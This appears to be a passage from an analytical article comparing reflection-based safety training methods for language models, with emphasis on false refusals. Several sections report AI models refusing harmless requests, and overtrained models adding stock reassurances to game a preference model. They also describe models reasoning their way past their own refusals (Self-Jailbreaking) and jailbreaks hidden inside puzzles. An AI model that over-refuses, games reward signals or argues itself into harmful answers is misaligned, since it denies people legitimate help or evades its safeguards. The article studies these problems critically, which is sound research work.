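If the chatbot's lesson about maximum doses goes into its training data instead of a memory, the lesson can affect replies even when the context is empty. Training needs far more examples than a context can hold, usually thousands, so people rarely read them all.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful replies, so they wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them. The first stage works like this:

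1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model criticises its answer in the light of a principle picked at random from the list.
3. It rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with other principles.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a *preference model*, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

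The researchers read critiques from their largest model and found that many were inaccurate or overstated. The revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

A wrong reflection can therefore lead to a better answer, but probably only under certain conditions. Every prompt in the critique stage was meant to provoke a harmful answer, so almost any criticism that made the answer more cautious would have helped. The same criticism would have made a good answer to the nurse worse. The researchers also trained the model on the rewritten answers without the critiques, so it never learned to imitate the faulty reasoning. Several later methods do train on the reasoning.

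The researchers also found that overtraining the model in the second stage made it respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or add stock reassurances to most of its replies to them, such as telling users that they were valued. The assistant had learned to raise the preference model's score, which is only a stand-in for good judgement. The paper predates XSTest and gives no false refusal rate, though the researchers asked human raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless.

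### STAR-S, step by step

STAR-S, from Wu and colleagues, trains on the reasoning itself. It uses models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply.

1. Software shows the model a request and ten written rules, five about safety and five about being informative and helpful. It also starts off the model's reasoning with a passage that the original model wrote without the rules, which often leads towards a harmful answer. The model has to notice the problem and change course.
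2. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, the software tries again with a hint: "This user request is harmful and violates OpenAI's policies, so it must be rejected." The hint adds that the reasoning so far may contain errors.
3. The classifier WildGuard filters the results. The software drops replies that answer harmful requests and replies that refuse harmless ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining examples.
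5. The fine-tuned model writes the next round of examples for the same requests, and training starts again from the original model.

Write x for the request, ẑ for the borrowed passage, z for the new reasoning and y for the reply. R stands for the rules and H for the hint. The model M writes the hinted examples with everything in its context:

(z, y) ~ M(R, x, H, ẑ)

Training then minimises a loss that leaves out R and H:

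L(θ) = −average of log p_θ(z, y | x, ẑ)

Lowering the loss L makes the reasoning and the reply more probable given only the request and the borrowed passage. The model therefore learns to reach the hint's conclusion without seeing the hint. The loss excludes the borrowed passage, so the model doesn't learn to write that kind of flawed reasoning.

The researchers used 5,000 prompts from the safety dataset WildJailbreak and 1,000 general prompts. They tested the results of the second round on six jailbreak benchmarks and two sets of harmless prompts, OKTest and XSTest. The table compares STAR-S with the original model, the original model given the rules in its prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning on replies written under the rules.

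| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B: safe under jailbreaks | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B: false refusals | Qwen3-14B: safe under jailbreaks | Qwen3-14B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 84.4% | 12.9% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.1% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 14.0% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 14.1% |

Two of the Qwen3 averages (14.8% and 95.8%) are recalculated from the individual benchmark scores, because the paper prints averages that don't match them.

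STAR-S made both models much safer. It also did slightly better than fine-tuning on reasoning from larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so a model's own reasoning can be good enough to train on. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the method also keeps false refusals in balance holds for the DeepSeek model they trained but not for Qwen3-14B, whose false refusals rose from 4.4% to 12.8% on XSTest and from 7.7% to 15.3% on OKTest.

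Putting the rules in Qwen3's prompt had already raised its false refusals to 14.8%, and training carried that caution into the weights, so the reflection steps don't seem to have caused the increase. One possible cause is the first safety rule, which requires the model to refuse requests involving "illegal, immoral, or harmful topics". The nurse's question involves a harmful topic, overdose, but the nurse isn't asking for anything harmful.

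The rules about being helpful limited false refusals. Removing them raised the false refusal rate from 11.6% to 15.9% on the DeepSeek model and from 14.1% to 18.7% on Qwen3, while safety hardly changed. Jailbreak safety improved with each round of training, but the researchers don't report false refusals for each round, so we can't tell whether more rounds make a model steadily more cautious.

### What the hint does to a wrong label

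The hint is correct only if the label "harmful" is correct. Suppose a developer applies the method to 10,000 prompts labelled harmful, but 500 of them (5%) are harmless. If the model rightly answers those 500, the software counts each answer as a failure and supplies the hint. The model may then write up to 500 fluent arguments for refusing harmless prompts.

As the researchers describe it, the filter keeps a reply to a "harmful" request if the reply refuses, so it would keep the mistaken argument and discard the correct answer.

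Wrong labels also become concentrated among the prompts that get the hint. Write e for the share of labels that are wrong, r for the chance that the model refuses a truly harmful prompt without help, and f for the chance that it refuses a mislabelled harmless one. The share of hinted prompts that are mislabelled is

e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

With e at 5% and f at 10%, the numbers for 10,000 prompts are:

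| Truly harmful prompts the model refuses unaided | Harmful prompts that get the hint | Harmless prompts that get the hint | Share of hinted prompts that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 450 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
| 95% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 99% | 95 | 450 | 83% |

As the model gets better at refusing harmful requests, a growing share of its remaining "failures" are harmless requests that were mislabeled as harmful and that the model was right to answer. These never exceed 5% of all prompts, so the overall effect on the model might be modest. But training on them would teach the model to refuse harmless requests that people mistake for harmful ones, which are the requests most like the nurse's.

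A human could check for errors by reviewing only the prompts that needed the hint. By the same calculation, if the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, the reviewer would read 925 prompts instead of 10,000, and almost half of those 925 would be errors.

When the model answers a harmful request, STAR-S gives it a second try with a hint, but when the model refuses a harmless one, STAR-S drops the example. The training data therefore lacks examples of how to reconsider a false refusal. Wu and colleagues could have produced them with a hint that the request is harmless and deserves an answer, but they did not try this.

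STAR-S trains on both the reasoning and the refusal, which may add to the problem. Kim and Kim found that the stock refusal statement accounts for many false refusals, and that training on rationales alone avoids much of the damage. STAR-S already excludes the borrowed passage from the loss, so it could exclude the stock statement in the same way.

That change would not fix a wrong label. Kim and Kim got their best results from rationales that named the specific harmful act in the request. A harmless request mislabelled as harmful, such as the nurse's question, contains no such act, so a model told to reject it would have to invent one.

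### Judgements inserted into pretraining text

Other methods don't rely on the model to write the first reflections. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. They also started much earlier, in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents.

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, researchers split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage, they inserted a classifier's verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an unsafe passage, they also inserted a marker that ends the text. A model trained on this data learns to judge each passage it writes and to stop after an unsafe one. Its reflections are brief labels that don't explain the verdict.

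A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced harmful text on 2.92% of test prompts before any fine-tuning, compared with 9.89% for a model trained on the same text without verdicts. The figure fell to 1.01% when another model added to each verdict a short note about what the next passage should cover.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on replies in the same format and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The standard model continued with harmful content 64.2% of the time. Inserting verdicts only in pretraining did not lower that rate (65.5%), inserting them only in fine-tuning cut it to 17.7%, and doing both cut it to 7.5%. Most of the benefit came from inserting verdicts in fine-tuning, and inserting them in pretraining helped only in combination with that.

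Li and colleagues tested for false refusals with 300 everyday requests. The model with verdicts replied helpfully to 96.0% of them and the standard model to 93.7%, a difference of seven requests. This is reassuring but not very informative, because everyday requests seldom sound dangerous. The researchers used XSTest to measure how well models classify text, not how often they refuse its harmless prompts.

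Two other results suggest that false refusals could be a problem. First, on a combination of safety tests, the classifier recognised 96.4% of the safe replies but only 62.6% of the safe prompts. In the fine-tuning data, its verdict on the user's prompt comes at the start of the reply, where a wrong "Unsafe" could do the most damage. Second, the model with verdicts in both stages raised more false alarms than the model with verdicts only in fine-tuning. For every 100 unsafe replies, it wrongly flagged about five safe ones, compared with about two, though it also caught about 91 of the unsafe ones, compared with 80.

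The researchers also built an artificial world of invented drugs that happens to resemble the paracetamol example. A model in this world is allowed to tell users what a drug does, even if the effect is dangerous, but not which drug causes a dangerous effect. Removing every mention of dangerous effects from the training text made the model very hard to attack but lowered its accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%. When training used verdicts and only the forbidden kind of text was removed, accuracy was 75% and the main attack worked 7.6% of the time.

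Part of that drop in accuracy was inevitable, because some permitted questions were about dangerous effects the model had never read about. But it illustrates a real drawback, since a chatbot that learned nothing about overdoses could not tell the nurse the safe limit.

### Rewarding reflections that end in a safe reply

In *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model writes the first reflections, and the model being trained writes the later ones itself. The method targets attacks that hide a harmful request inside a puzzle, so that the harm appears only partway through the answer.

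In the first stage, the researchers collected the model's answers to 1,500 such attacks and cut each one off at a random point. GPT-5 then wrote a first-person reflection on what was wrong and what to do instead, and a refusal replaced the rest of the answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples and 500 general ones. Their instructions to GPT-5 called the cut-off answer an "incorrect partial solution", so GPT-5, like the model in STAR-S, was given the verdict before it wrote the reflection.

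In the second stage, the model writes its own reflections, and reinforcement learning rewards them according to how the reply ends. The bonus λ was 0.3 in the main experiments:

| | Final reply is harmless | Final reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model reflected** | 1 + λ = 1.3 | −λ = −0.3 |
| **The model did not reflect** | 1 | 0 |

The model gains from reflecting only if the final reply is harmless, and a refusal is always harmless. Under this formula, needlessly refusing the nurse's question after a reflection would earn 1.3, while answering it correctly without a reflection would earn 1. The training mix included ordinary requests, but the formula has no penalty for refusing them.

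The method made the model much more resistant to attacks. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 10.0% of one set of puzzle attacks at first, 88.2% after the first stage and 92.3% after the second. The quality of the teacher made little difference, since the model still resisted 90.9% when GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-5. Skipping the first stage and telling the model to reflect in a set format during reinforcement learning gave 87.9%, but the model then did worse on a test of robustness to misleading wording.

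As with Constitutional AI, imperfect reflections still made the model safer, so developers who only want to stop attacks don't need perfect explanations. But because the method works almost regardless of what the reflections contain, its success is little evidence that they are sound.

Ma and colleagues do not report a false refusal rate. Their model scored 100% on XSTest, but they used only the benchmark's 200 harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would also have scored 100%. They also tested mathematics and general knowledge, where scores stayed about the same or improved. When they raised λ to 0.8, general scores fell. They report that removing the bonus weakened the defence, but three of the five scores for that version are identical to the scores before reinforcement learning, which may be a reporting error.

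Reasoning can also weaken a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that models trained to reason about harmless mathematics and code sometimes used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user meant well. Similarly, in *REFLECTOR*, three reasoning models built on Llama 8B resisted only 10% to 12% of a set of toxic requests, while Llama-3.1-8B itself resisted 38.5%.

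### Rewarding reflections that fix the mistake

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, reward a reflection only if it helps the model succeed on a second try. They tested the method on software function calls and arithmetic puzzles, and did not study refusals.

The loop works like Reflexion's, with a program as the evaluator, but it also changes the model's weights. When a second attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning rewards only the words of the explanation that the model wrote after its first failure.

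The model reflects only after a confirmed failure, so it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This avoids the break-even problem described earlier, but the method needs a reliable outside check.

Training roughly doubled how often Qwen2-7B's reflections fixed a failed function call. The original model repaired 9% of its failures (raising accuracy from 66.4% to 69.4%), and the trained model repaired 18% (from 72.2% to 77.3%). On the arithmetic puzzles, training raised the share of failures that Qwen2.5-1.5B repaired from 4% to 16%. In one example, the reflection became shorter and clearer after training.

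More surprisingly, training the models to write better reflections also improved their first attempts, before any reflection. Across the four models trained on function calls, first-try accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 percentage points, while the extra gain from a second try grew only from 3.5 points to 4.7. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. The reflections may also have contained parts of the solution, in which case rewarding them would have taught the models the task directly.

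The method could work for refusals if a person supplied the check. For example, if a clinician marked the refusal to the nurse as wrong, the model could write several reflections, and the developer could reward those that led it to answer. This would be the first method in this section to reward a model for correcting a false refusal.

But a reflection that is too broad would earn the same reward as a good one. "Answer every dose question" would lead the model to answer just as reliably as a note about standard safety limits. To tell them apart, the developer could also test each reflection on a similar but harmful request, such as the message from the person who wants to die, and reward it only if the model gets both cases right. This would apply the principle behind the paired examples in *Membrane* to training. No one appears to have published an experiment that tries this.

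None of the five methods checks whether each reflection is true. Where there is a check, it applies to the reply that follows:

| Method | Who writes the reflection | What checks the result | What happened to false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model | A preference model scores replies in the second stage | No rate reported, but overtraining led to harsh and formulaic replies |
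| STAR-S | The model, sometimes after being told the verdict | A classifier checks whether the reply refuses | Little change on one model, more than doubled on the other |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | A small classifier during training, then the model | No check on individual verdicts | No increase on everyday requests, untested on alarming ones |
| REFLECTOR | GPT-5, then the model | Judge models check whether the final reply is harmful | Not reported |
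| Reflect, Retry, Reward | The model | A program checks the second attempt | Not applicable, since the tasks were function calls and arithmetic |

### Undoing a trained lesson

An operator can delete a single mistaken lesson from a memory, but a developer has only a few cruder ways to remove it from the weights.

One option is to remove the whole round of training. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and stores the changes in a small separate set of numbers. Removing that set restores the original model but also removes the protection against jailbreaks.

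A more selective option is to delete the bad examples and retrain. This is fairly practical with STAR-S, which uses only a few thousand examples and starts from the original model each round. The developer would need a record of which case each example came from. They would also need to check the examples from later rounds, because a model that had already learned the mistake wrote them.

The same repair would take far more computation if the mistake entered during pretraining. Preparing the 100 billion tokens for Safety Reflection Pretraining took about 3,200 GPU-hours even with an optimised system, and the developer would have to repeat the pretraining as well.

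Switching off visible reflection may not help either. When Ma and colleagues prevented their model from producing the marker that opens a reflection, its resistance to puzzle attacks fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%. They conclude that the model had internalised the habit of correcting itself. It may also have learned to refuse such requests whether or not it reflects. In both cases, an error learned from reflections could persist after the model stops writing them.

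Yet further training can weaken a habit by accident. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. Its rate of harmful replies stayed at zero when they mixed in a few of the original training examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two precautions, the rate rose to 20.75%. Unrelated training might also weaken a mistaken habit of refusing, but a developer could not control which habits survived.

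A developer can combine memory and training by keeping each new lesson in memory until outside evidence confirms it, and only then adding it to the training data.
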